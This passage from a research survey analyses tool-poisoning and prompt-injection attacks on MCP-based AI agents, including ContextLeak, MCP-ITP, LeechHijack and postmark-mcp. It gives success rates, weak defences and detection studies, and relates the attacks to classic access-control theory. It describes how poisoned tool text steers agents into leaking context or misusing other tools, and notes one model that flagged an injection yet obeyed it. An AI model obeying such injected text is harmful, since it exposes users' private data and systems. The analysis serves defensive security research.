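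Calling the 66 tools "vulnerable" is also slightly misleading, because they were benign and mostly had nothing wrong with their code. A malicious tool can exploit any tool that needs a ticker or a formatted list by posing as a helper. The researchers installed the malicious tools themselves, so the 75% does not measure how likely a user is to have one.

Success depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, agents called the malicious tool in 75.2% of attempts to run it first and 42.4% of attempts to run it second. The rates fell to 57.9% and 21.3% with GPT-OSS-120B, and to 25.9% and 13.5% with Llama-4-Scout. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models better understand how one tool might depend on another, and they saw Llama-4-Scout make invalid calls. But Chord had developed the malicious tools on GPT-4o, which probably also helped the attack succeed with that model.

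The researchers then tried four existing defences on ten of the vulnerable tools. One removed unnecessary tools, one marked tool output as data, one searched that output for injected instructions, and one reduced the data the agent sent to tools. None clearly worked. The last should have been the most relevant to harvesting, but when the malicious tool ran first, the harvesting rate was 54.9% with the defence and 49.4% without it. Each result is based on roughly 50 attempts, so small differences could be due to chance.

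Li and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, a system that keeps tools apart and asks the user before one tool receives another's data. In all ten trials, its planner placed the false taxi-fare tool directly after the honest one. They count this as a failure because people tire of permission prompts and approve them. The worry is reasonable, but an attentive user could still have refused, and the experiment did not measure how many users would.

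### ContextLeak: obtaining the conversation itself

A malicious tool can also be designed to obtain information that no other tool produced, such as the user's prompt, which it typically receives only if the agent passes it on. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent will often pass on such information if the tool's name and description suggest that the tool needs it to work properly.

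The attacks targeted the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and the list of installed tools. Each might reveal something sensitive, such as an illness or the systems a company uses. Every time, the agent chose the malicious tool and copied the information into its input fields, and code in the tool could then have forwarded it to the attacker. The attacker needed no access to the victim's model or files.

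In the main test, the researchers simulated 200 users whose agents each had a few honest tools and one malicious tool. GPT-4o had written the earlier conversations. The agents ran on Qwen-3-8B, the model on which the researchers had developed the attack, and they then tried the same attack on other models. These are some of the rates at which agents called the malicious tool:

| Agent's model | Tool seeking the prompt | Tool seeking the conversation | Tool seeking the tool list |
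|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

Agents that called the tool usually gave it most of the information it was designed to collect. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.95 for prompts and 0.91 for conversations, on a scale where 1 is an exact copy. It also named 84% of the user's installed tools. These averages exclude cases where the agent did not call the tool.

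The attack was less successful in its only test on a commercial agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools and called the malicious one in 22 of 100 trials. Random choice would have picked it about five times, so the tool's description still had considerable influence. In those 22 cases, the similarity to the real conversation averaged 0.77. The lower call rate may reflect a more cautious model, but the larger number of honest tools could also have contributed, since adding honest tools weakened the attack on tool lists in the simulations.

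Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that in most cases the agent called the malicious tool first and then nothing else, so the user's task may not have been completed. A user who asked for a flight and got nothing might investigate. The malicious tool also ran too early to capture the results of other tools, something the tools in *Les Dissonances* could do. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches but have not tested this.

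They tried two kinds of defence. The first was to use models that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Model | Called the malicious tool (seeking the prompt) | Chose the correct tool without an attack | Quality of tool input, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 18% | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 8% | 15% | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 10% | 17% | 2.57 |
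| Meta-SecAlign | 42% | 17% | 3.30 |

StruQ and SecAlign sharply reduced the attack's success. Jia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models becoming worse at using tools, but that explanation fits their own figures poorly. The rate of correct choices fell by only one to three percentage points, while calls to the malicious tool fell by more than three-quarters, although the quality of the input dropped more noticeably. A larger problem with the test is that the original model chose the correct tool only 18% of the time, too rarely to be useful as an agent. The test therefore provides little evidence of what similar training would do to a capable model.

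The second defence was to scan the tools' names and descriptions before installation. Four detectors, including one built for MCP, missed 97% to 100% of 200 malicious tools. They rarely flagged benign tools either. The detectors mostly look for injected commands, but the malicious tools' descriptions contained plausible reasons for requesting information.

Jia and colleagues also discuss checking what the agent is about to send, but they did not test this. They point out that legitimate tools often need context too. A translation tool, for example, has to receive the text it will translate, even if the text is private.

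### A poisoned tool that the agent never calls

In the attacks above, the agent calls the malicious tool. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent does not call the malicious tool. Instead, that tool's description leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool with more power. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to read a file, but the poisoned description leads the agent to call a legitimate file-writing tool instead and alter the private key that the user needs to log in to other machines.

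This works because the agent's model typically receives the descriptions of all available tools, including those it never uses. The log would contain only a call to the file-writing tool. An investigator might blame that tool or the model, and removing only the tools that had run would leave in place the tool whose description prompted the call.

In *MCP-ITP*, "implicit" means that the agent never runs the poisoned tool, which differs from its meaning in "implicit toxicity". It is less clear whether the attack is also implicit toxicity. The agent was allowed to call the file-writing tool and that tool was allowed to change the key, so every action was permitted and the harm is implicit in that sense. But the publisher of the poisoned tool had no permission to write files and got the agent to do it for him, so the attack looks more like an enlargement of his authority if judged by what he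 gained. Security researchers call an agent used this way a confused deputy.

The tests covered 12 agent configurations and used 548 cases based on real MCP servers. The attack's highest success rate was 84.2%, against GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. The lowest was 7.4%, and the simple average across the 12 configurations was about 53%. All of the models now have newer versions or successors, so these results are historical.

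Three Qwen3 models were tested with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before acting. Reasoning made all three much more vulnerable. For example, the rate for the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 28.8% to 69.9%. This may be because a model that reasons more about how its tools fit together takes false claims about them more seriously.

### How current frameworks fare

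The framework between the tool and the model could in principle inspect tool descriptions or reject suspicious ones. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), researchers at the software monitoring company Dynatrace, found that none of the frameworks they examined does so on purpose. They tested 11 frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's API with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, a total of 9,720 combinations.

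Each agent had a benign server with tools for reading files and sending web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned tools. A folder contained a planted secret. In many scenarios, the poisoned text was written to make the agent read the secret with one benign tool and send it out with another. Each tool had permission for its action.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid tests. Nine of the 12 setups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Other design choices seem to explain the three exceptions. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, partly because it won't load two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios where the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing call. In smolagents, where the model writes code to use its tools, the rate was 34.4%.

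Differences between models were far larger:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The 22.9% success rate combines several outcomes. In 255 tests, or 2.8% of the valid ones, the planted secret reached the researchers' receiving server. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. Most of the remaining 1,371 involved a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call but could not send anything further. A real attacker would have received whatever such a call contained, so 2.8% probably understates the danger. Reading 22.9% as the rate of stolen secrets would overstate it. Still, these results are stronger evidence than a count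 of the calls a model proposes, which is what Shaikh and Montaruli say earlier benchmarks, including *MCP-ITP*, measure.

In this study, several of the strongest models did best, whereas *Les Dissonances*, *ContextLeak* and *MCP-ITP* all report some version of the opposite pattern, in which more capable models are easier to fool. The results probably differ because the attacks do. Many of the 45 scenarios told the agent fairly openly to send a secret file to a strange address, which a well-trained model can recognise as an attack. A travel tool's request for the user's location is much harder to recognise as one. Shaikh and Montaruli also note that their scenarios came from published techniques, which some models may have seen in training. The low rates for recent Claude models therefore suggest that they resist known, blunt attacks, but don't show that they would refuse a tool whose requests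 seem plausible.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten tests, but in four of them it identified the text as prompt injection and still made the call.

Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on MCP information unchanged. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said the host should review tool calls. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said they expect users to connect only to servers they trust, although deepset agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

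This last position has some merit, since no framework can make a dishonest publisher honest, but it treats trust as all or nothing. Someone can trust a stranger's server to report the weather without agreeing to let its publisher direct their file and email tools, and the frameworks give them no way to express that distinction.

### Risky combinations of harmless tools

An agent can also be at risk when none of its tools is malicious. The usual concern is an agent that can read text from strangers, read private data and send information out. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem* calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". For example, if an agent has an ordinary web reader, document search tool and email tool, an instruction on a web page can cause it to email a private document to whoever wrote the page.

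Noma Security analyzed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. Of the MCP servers that could communicate externally, half also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data in the same toolset, according to Help Net Security. Noma sells protection against these risks, and the published summary doesn't explain how Noma classified data as sensitive or input as untrusted.

Noma's example is an attack called ContextCrush. A developer asks a coding agent for help, and the agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library on Context7, a documentation service. Hidden instructions tell the agent to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls. The developer sees what looks like normal help with their code.

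Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) gives further figures from Noma's analysis. Of the MCP servers in organisations, 76% had high-risk capabilities and 60% could change data or system state. The article concludes that most company agents could cause irreversible damage. That goes too far, because a tool that adds a calendar entry also changes data, and the user can delete the entry.

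In another respect, Noma's figures may understate the problem, because they describe individual toolsets and an agent often uses several. Suppose one server reads web pages, another searches company documents and a third sends email. None has the full combination, so none would count towards Noma's half, but an agent connected to all three has everything needed for the attack.

The number of possible routes also grows faster than the number of tools. If any tool's result can end up in any other tool's input, n tools have:

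n × (n − 1) possible routes

Five tools have 20 possible routes from one tool to another, and 20 tools have 380. Most of these routes will never carry private data, and many will never be used. But a company that approves tools one at a time reviews 20 descriptions and none of the 380 routes. Adding a 21st tool creates 40 more routes, including one from every previously approved tool to the new tool's publisher, which may not have existed when those tools were approved.

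## How these attacks differ from permission escalation

Permission escalation means gaining access that a system's rules deny. Most of the attacks described so far need no such access, so computer security's theory and defences against escalation only partly apply to them.

### A conventional escalation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes an escalation on a shared computer. The system kept a catalogue of users and their passwords, which ordinary users had no permission to read. When a user's program requested a file, the operating system checked the request against this catalogue, using part of the program's own memory as workspace. If the program gave a name that wasn't in the catalogue, the operating system rejected the request but left the catalogue data it had read in that memory. The program could then read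 other users' passwords there, and the attacker could log in as any of those users.

The rules barred the attacker from reading the catalogue, but the operating system did not erase its workspace, and this flaw let the attacker read the catalogue anyway. Erasing the workspace would have stopped the attack without changing anyone's permissions.

The postmark-mcp email tool did not need to exploit a permission-escalation flaw or do anything its permissions forbade, so a security update to the user's system would not have stopped it.

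### What access control decides

Access control decides whether a program may perform a certain operation on a certain object, such as reading a file. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the first volume of the same report, sets out the classic design, the reference monitor. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can take the form of a table, M, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object and the permitted operations in each cell. If subject s asks to perform operation r on object o, the rule is:

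allow the request if and only if r is in M[s, o]

Anderson requires the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to check every request and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. But a mechanism that met all three requirements would still have let postmark-mcp send its extra copy, because the rule contains the program, the object and the operation, but not the user's purpose. Anderson acknowledges part of this limit in the second volume, noting in a discussion of another attack that an operating system generally cannot determine a programmer's intent from a sequence of actions.

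The design also gives a program the access that its user is authorised to have. An unsandboxed local tool gets its authority in much the same way today.

### What a service can do with permitted access

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers what can go wrong even when access control works perfectly. A customer runs a service, a program someone else owns, and has prevented all unauthorised access. The service can still fail to do what it advertises or leak the customer's input to the program's owner. Wrong results give the customer evidence for a claim against the owner, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

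This description fits postmark-mcp almost exactly, although the copying did leave a trace in the sender's logs. It also fits the weather tool that records queries, and the weather tool that receives the user's oncology appointment because the agent copies it from the calendar.

Lampson proposes rules to stop a service from leaking its caller's data. The service must keep no memory between calls, and the caller must determine everything the service sends through its legitimate channels. An email tool, for example, could not add to the recipients listed in the agent's call. However, the rules rely on an operating system that the user trusts to enforce them. A remote weather tool runs on its publisher's machine, where the user has no such system, so the user can only limit what the agent sends to the tool.

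LeechHijack, in which a tool gets the agent to answer a stranger's questions, fits this account less well. The user eventually gets the right result, and the attacker doesn't need the user's data. Lampson discusses the bill for a service as a way to leak information, since the service could encode data in the amount of computing time it uses. He notes that this leak disappears if the customer pays for the computing. An agent's user normally pays for the model, which is why the attacker can profit from LeechHijack.

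### Borrowing another program's authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, let users name a file to receive debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it with debugging information.

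The compiler had authority from both the user and its own special permission, and it could not specify which to use for which file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user without a right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

The closest agent case is *MCP-ITP*, where a poisoned tool's description leads the agent to alter a private key with a legitimate file-writing tool. The agent corresponds to the compiler, and the description to the file name. But the compiler received the file name as a specific input, whereas an agent's model reads the user's request, every tool description and every reply in one context. Capabilities would help if the agent held only the right to read the file the user had asked about, but not if it also held the user's right to change the key.

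Postmark-mcp is a Trojan horse, which Hardy calls the companion problem to the confused deputy. In a Trojan horse attack, the user gives a program authority by running it, and the program abuses that authority. Postmark-mcp is not a confused deputy, because the agent made the right request and the tool itself did something extra.

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) found confused deputies on Android phones. Android gave each app its own permissions, but apps could send each other messages. When a user pressed certain buttons in the Settings app, one part of Settings sent a message to another part, which turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off. The second part accepted the same message from any app, so an app without permission to control Wi-Fi could have Settings do it.

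The researchers built attacks on 15 such vulnerabilities in 5 of Android's 16 core apps. They also surveyed 872 apps and found that 320 had permissions as well as a component that other apps could contact in the background. These apps were at risk, but the survey didn't show that they were vulnerable.

Felt and colleagues call this privilege escalation, even though Settings did only what it had permission to do. They treat each app as a separate subject with its own row in the table, and the app that sent the message had no entry for Wi-Fi. *MCP-ITP* is hard to classify for the same reason. The harm is implicit if the whole agent counts as one subject, but explicit if each tool does. Where users grant access to the whole agent process, the system enforces permissions only for the agent as a whole, but a user who thinks of the tools as separate programs would probably expect it to enforce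 them for each tool.

The Android study deliberately excludes apps that share data they obtained legitimately, because it covers access to resources, not what happens to data afterwards. The study therefore wouldn't cover the oncology appointment.

### Taking computation without breaking in

Cryptocurrency mining on websites is an earlier example of taking computation within granted permissions. In 2017, a service called Coinhive began offering website owners a script that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on visitors' computers. Mining uses large amounts of computation for a chance to earn coins. Browsers let scripts compute, so the script didn't need to read visitors' files or escape the browser's restrictions. Visitors paid for the electricity, and their computers ran slower while the page was open. Some attackers broke into websites to plant such scripts, but even they didn't have to break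 into visitors' computers.

Consent was the main difference between an acceptable browser miner and an abusive one. The browser would run much the same script whether a site openly asked visitors to mine instead of seeing advertisements or mined without telling them. Similarly, an MCP server could openly request model output through the protocol's sampling feature, while LeechHijack obtains it by deception.

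The agent attack most similar to mining is the direct theft of processor time that Hu and colleagues describe. They classify it as an attack on availability, which covers the victim's loss but not the attacker's gain, the purpose of mining. LeechHijack is less similar because the user's model does the work, and the user's own processor may show no unusual load.

### The cases compared

The table includes the 1972 password theft and browser mining for comparison. The third case, from *Beyond Max Tokens*, is a tool that requires a series of long, pointless calls before it returns a result.

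| Case | Permission used | Declared behaviour | What the user loses | Is the model misled? | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark-mcp | Sending email | Sends the user's email | Private messages | No | Extra address in the sending service's logs |
| LeechHijack | Returning text and using the network | Does an ordinary job, such as reporting the weather | Paid model output | Yes, by the tool's reply | Unrelated question and answer in the agent's log |
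| Pointless calls | Returning text | Returns a result after several steps | Money and computing capacity | Yes, by the tool's text | Long series of calls and a larger bill |
| Collecting data from other tools | Receiving what the agent sends | Uses extra details to do its job better | Private data | Yes, by the description or input fields | The private data in the agent's call |
| Poisoned tool in *MCP-ITP* | The agent's access to another tool | Offers a function that the agent never calls | A private key, in the paper's example | Yes, by the description | A harmful call to the legitimate tool |
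| Browser mining | Running scripts | Displays a web page | Electricity and processor time | No model involved | Heavy processor load |
| 1972 password theft | None that covered the passwords | None relevant | Secrecy of passwords | No model involved | None |

The last row shows that attacks within permissions are not inherently harder to notice. Anderson says that the password theft left no trace, whereas postmark-mcp left its publisher's address in the logs. The traces an attack leaves depend on where it happens, not on whether it breaks a permission.

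### Harm in the code and harm through the model

One way to separate these attacks is to imagine a careful person making the tool calls instead of a model. A person using postmark-mcp would enter the client's address, and the tool would still send the extra copy of the email. But someone who asked LeechHijack's weather tool about New York and got a chemistry question would probably stop. The email attack happens in the tool's code, while LeechHijack depends on the model accepting the question as part of its task.

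The line of code added to postmark-mcp blind-copied every message, whichever model wrote it. Attacks that steer the model succeed only some of the time, and how often depends heavily on the model. Better models may therefore reduce how often these attacks succeed, but they would not have stopped the blind copies.

The attacks also differ in the evidence they leave. To steer a model, an attacker has to give it text to read, and a complete log of the agent's work normally includes that text. Harm done by a tool's code may leave no trace in that log. The remote weather tool that stores queries on its publisher's server may be the hardest case to detect, even though it doesn't need to deceive the model.

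Many attacks combine steering the model with ordinary code. The tool that collects the oncology appointment steers the model into sending it, and ordinary code then stores it. LeechHijack's code determines when to ask a question and stores the weather report until the answer comes back. A reviewer who reads only the code or only the log could therefore miss part of the attack.

### The Trojan horse objection

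These attacks could be seen as just the old Trojan horse, which Anderson credits D. J. Edwards with identifying. Anderson describes a text editor so useful that people run it even though a stranger wrote it. The editor has to open a user's files to do its job, so it can also copy them to a place where the attacker can read them. postmark-mcp is the same attack with an email tool instead of a text editor.

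A Trojan horse also works without exploiting a flaw, so Hu and colleagues don't answer the objection by contrasting these attacks with malware that does exploit one. Their more useful distinction is that a person usually starts traditional malware directly, whereas an agent decides when to call a tool. The attacker therefore has to persuade the user to install the tool and then, in most of these attacks, get the model to call it.

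Because a model interprets a tool's text, an attacker can use that text to do some things that once required running a program. A Trojan horse has to run, whereas the poisoned tool in *MCP-ITP* is never run. The text can also get the attacker data that the tool itself cannot access. The 1972 editor could copy only files it could open, but a remote weather tool with no calendar access can obtain an appointment by instructing the model to send it.

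Stealing computation predates language models, but a thief generally needed to get a suitable program running on the victim's machine. With LeechHijack, the attacker sends a question in ordinary language, and the victim's model generates the answer. The same small piece of code can therefore relay questions on unrelated subjects, such as chemistry and law.

The sceptic is right about postmark-mcp, and right that the other attacks also rely on people accepting something with a hidden purpose. But the old protection may not be enough. Anderson says that a Trojan horse succeeds only where there is lax control over which programs people install on a system. Stricter control would help with malicious code, but a review of a tool's code could easily miss a misleading description or a question that a server sends months later.

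### Whether finer permissions would make every case a violation

Another objection is that the permissions are simply too broad. If the rules allowed only what each task needed, every one of these attacks would break a rule, and implicit toxicity would disappear as a category. The access rule would then include the task, t:

allow the request if and only if r is in M[s, o, t]

This works well for the blind-copied email. The agent's call names the client as the recipient, so the rule could allow delivery only to that address, making the publisher's copy a violation. Something other than the tool would have to compare the outgoing message with the agent's call, because a malicious tool could misreport where it sent the message. The rule would also need exceptions for companies that want automatic archive copies, but these are manageable.

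Tighter restrictions also work against some versions of LeechHijack. If a local weather tool could contact only the forecast service, it could not fetch the attacker's questions or easily send back the answers. It could still include a question in its code and waste the user's tokens, but the attacker would gain little. Even a remote weather tool could be restricted to returning a temperature and one of twenty words for sky conditions, which would leave no room for a chemistry question.

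A remote search tool is much harder to restrict, because it has to return free text. If a student asks an agent to find and solve practice questions in organic chemistry, the tool returns a question and the agent answers it, as the student wanted. If another user asks for a hotel in New York and the same tool returns the same question, sending it may be theft. The program, the object and the operation are identical in both cases, so to tell them apart the system has to determine what the text means and whether it serves the user's task.

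If another model made that decision and its output were treated as a permission, the model would not meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse and test completely. It would also make mistakes, as the judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. Adding the task to the access rule does not remove the problem if the system still has to guess whether a piece of text belongs to that task.

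Detailed rules also have drawbacks. Hardy recalls that each new permission to open files created security problems in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. By his last count, the conditions for opening a single file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". His company's programs at least behaved in fixed ways, but an agent may choose different tools for the same request on different days.

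The objection is therefore strongest when the harm shows up in something a simple rule can check, such as a recipient, a file or a network address, and weakest when it lies in the meaning of text the tool is expected to return. Operators should still narrow an agent's permissions where they can, because a rule that stops the blind copies is useful even if it doesn't stop LeechHijack.

### The dispute between Ox Security and Anthropic

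In April 2026, Ox Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether a user's permission makes a dangerous feature acceptable. The dispute concerned STDIO, which applications use to start a local MCP server as a program and exchange text with it. To start the server, the application needs a command that tells the operating system what to run.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that Ox first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an online research agent that let users supply the command for starting an MCP server. Any operating system command would run, even if it didn't start a server. The user would get an error message, but only after the command had run. Ox traced the behaviour through a LangChain component to Anthropic's original MCP code and called it a systemic vulnerability.

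LangChain and Anthropic both replied that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic said it was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to state that developers were responsible for securing their own code. Ox objected that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them could not be expected to each find and fix the same problem.

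Anthropic's argument is reasonable for someone who configures an agent on their own laptop. STDIO exists to start programs, and a person who can edit its settings can usually run the same commands without MCP, so they gain no new permissions. The misleading error message is a defect, but it doesn't escalate permissions.

By contrast, if a company running a hosted service lets outsiders supply the command, a stranger can run programs on its server, which would normally be a serious escalation. The stranger might well approve the change, but the company and its customers would be harmed. Ox says it ran commands on six official services with paying customers and obtained ten entries rated critical or high in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ox sells security products, and ITPro does not report independent tests of these claims. If the claims are accurate, Anthropic has not answered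 them by appealing to user permission.

It is less clear who should fix the problem. Hardy asked "Who is to blame?" about the lost billing records and pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when its developers wrote it, but became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Anthropic could similarly say that its code was safe until other developers exposed it to strangers. But if many developers make the same mistake with the same component, changing the component may be more effective than warning each of them. Ox has a good case for safer defaults, even if the developers of the individual services also made mistakes.

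### What consent at installation settles

Consent can justify an action only if the person who gives it has the right to accept the risk and knows roughly what they are accepting. The person who consents on the hosted services does not have that right, and the person who consents to postmark-mcp does not know even roughly what they are accepting.

Better permission prompts might not have helped the users of postmark-mcp. Felt and colleagues describe how Android listed the resources an app wanted before installation, while browsers and iPhones asked when an app tried to use one. An accurate list for postmark-mcp would have said that it could send email, and a user would have been right to approve that. The approval explains why the system allowed the blind copies, but it doesn't show that the user agreed to them. The clients and colleagues whose information was in those emails had agreed to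 neither the tool's access nor the copying.

Consent at installation therefore helps determine whether the harm was implicit or explicit, but it doesn't settle who was responsible for it. A publisher who deliberately copies private messages is responsible for doing so, whatever the user clicked. Users who ignore a clear and specific warning may share responsibility, as may companies that install unknown tools on sensitive systems. An application's developer has a weaker excuse if the consent prompt conceals the risk or appears so often that people stop reading it.

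## Finding such tools before they run

A marketplace can inspect a tool before listing it, and a company can inspect one before installing it. Hu and colleagues divide the available methods into those that examine a tool's code and those that examine its text, which is whatever the agent's model reads, including a skill's instructions.

### What an inspector can examine

Tool poisoning puts the harmful part in a tool's text, where an inspector may find it. In the postmark-mcp email tool, the harmful part was in the code, so an inspector would have needed static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines code without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the tool in an isolated environment with invented users and files and watching what it does.

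A remote tool's code runs on the publisher's server, so an inspector has little more to examine than the tool's description and its replies to test requests. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the open internet, points out that even when the source code is public, an inspector cannot tell from it or from registry entries how a deployed server is configured or behaves.

A tool's description alone can still be useful when the publisher is honest. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a program that uses only tool descriptions to predict where a server might be vulnerable to prompt injection. Its developers tested it on 20 popular open-source servers, withholding the code so that they could later check the predictions against it. But the program looks for accidental weaknesses. A publisher who makes a tool harmful on purpose also writes its description, and has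 no reason to mention the harmful part.

Judging tools by their text can also penalise developers who describe powerful tools honestly. In tests reported in *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a Cisco scanner that judged tools by their descriptions labelled some legitimately powerful ones unsafe. A developer who leaves a tool's powerful functions out of its description may therefore get fewer warnings.

### Comparing the description with the code

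If an inspector has both the text and the code, the obvious step is to compare them. Shi and colleagues did this on a large scale in their June 2026 study of description-code inconsistency. They define a tool as inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

claimed functions ≠ actual functions

actual effects ⊈ claimed effects

A tool's functions are the jobs it does, and its effects are what running it does to its surroundings, such as changing a file or sending data elsewhere. The symbol ⊈ means that at least one actual effect is not among the claimed ones. The functions have to match exactly, but a tool can claim effects it doesn't have and still be consistent.

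Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes, four concerning functions and three concerning effects. They illustrate all seven with variations on a tool that searches for files:

| Subtype | Claimed in the description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Searches local files | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Searches local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
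| Misclaimed function | Searches local files | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Excessive resource use | Searches local files | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Changed state | Searches local files | Also opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Data leakage | Searches local files | Also uploads the user's query |

An overclaimed function usually just disappoints the user. The last three subtypes are closer to implicit toxicity because the user gets the search they asked for along with something they didn't ask for. However, a careless developer could have caused any of them.

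### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find these inconsistencies. It extracts a tool's description and main function, then collects the project's own helper functions that the main function uses, up to three levels deep. It also lists any calls that could access the network, files or stored secrets. It generally doesn't collect code from outside libraries, so it could miss harmful code in a dependency.

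The program then gives the description and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because models' answers tend to follow the way a question is framed, DCIChecker uses one prompt to ask whether the description and code are consistent and another to ask whether they are inconsistent. If both answers give the same label, including the same subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, it uses a third prompt to have the model weigh the two sets of reasons and decide.

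The researchers checked the results by hand on 400 real tools. Precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the program flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether they are consistent | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Ask whether they are inconsistent | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Ask both and arbitrate | 96.00% | 97.46% |

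The model's errors depended heavily on how the question was framed. It missed more than half of the inconsistent tools when it only had to confirm consistency. When it only had to look for inconsistency, it missed none but raised many more false alarms. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so the outcome often depended on the third prompt.

The recall of 97.46% is probably too high for ordinary use, because of how Shi and colleagues chose the 400 tools. Half were tools that DCIChecker had already flagged, whereas it flagged only about 11% of the tools it examined in the full survey. Among the 200 it had passed, the reviewers found five that were inconsistent, or 2.5%. Applying these rates to the survey, where it flagged 1,907 tools and passed 15,123, gives:

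1,907 × 96% ≈ 1,831 inconsistent tools found

15,123 × 2.5% ≈ 378 inconsistent tools missed

1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83% recall

This recall estimate is rough because it is based on only five missed tools. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The precision doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the flagged tools.

### How many real tools are inconsistent

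The survey covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. DCIChecker found that 1,907 of the tools (9.93%) had descriptions inconsistent with their code. The study calls all 19,200 tools "description-code pairs", but 2,170 had no description to compare with the code. Among the 17,030 tools with descriptions, 11.20% were inconsistent. Just 183 of the 2,214 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

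These figures don't measure how often tools are malicious. Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of the cases, and the largest subtype was overclaiming, at 35.4%. Many developers had apparently described features they intended to build, or had changed the code without updating the description. One tool that advertised local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates instead, which seems more like a copying mistake than an attack.

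Undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%:

1,907 × 24.8% ≈ 473 tools

473 ÷ 19,200 ≈ 2.5% of all tools

Even this count includes tools that are rarely dangerous, such as Shi and colleagues' example of a document tool that leaves an intermediate file on the disk. Data leakage is only one of the three kinds of side effect, so it was the main problem in fewer than 473 tools, or 2.5% of the total. Other tools may have leaked data as a secondary problem, since the study counts each case under a single main subtype.

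The examples of leakage also vary in seriousness. A tool that was supposed to repeat a message added a secret key from the user's machine to its reply, which is hard to excuse. Another, described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (software that recognises text in images), uploaded the file to an outside service. Shi and colleagues read this as a promise to convert the file locally, but "local" may only describe where the file is stored. A user with a confidential PDF should be told about the upload, but the wording is weak evidence that the developer meant to hide it.

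### Scanners against known malicious tools

Inconsistent tools are mostly not malicious, so a survey of them doesn't show how well scanners find malicious ones. Hu and colleagues tested this directly in *MalTool*, using 13 malicious behaviours:

| What the behaviour damages | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the tool's input to an attacker; saving that input locally for later theft; sending local files to an attacker; searching for credentials; misusing credentials |
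| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or reference documents; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading an attacker's program |
| Availability | Occupying the processor; occupying the graphics chip; delaying the reply; encrypting files |

A local tool without a sandbox could typically do all of these within its permissions. The list does not include LeechHijack's theft of model output. The harm in these samples comes from the code, not from text that steers the model.

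The test set contained 1,300 standalone malicious tools and 5,727 real tools with harmful code added. Language models wrote the harmful functions, and automated tests confirmed that each one worked. One sample is an email tool that sends each message as usual but also sends its contents to an attacker, much as postmark-mcp did. For comparison, Hu and colleagues collected 4,846 unaltered real tools from 1,147 code repositories.

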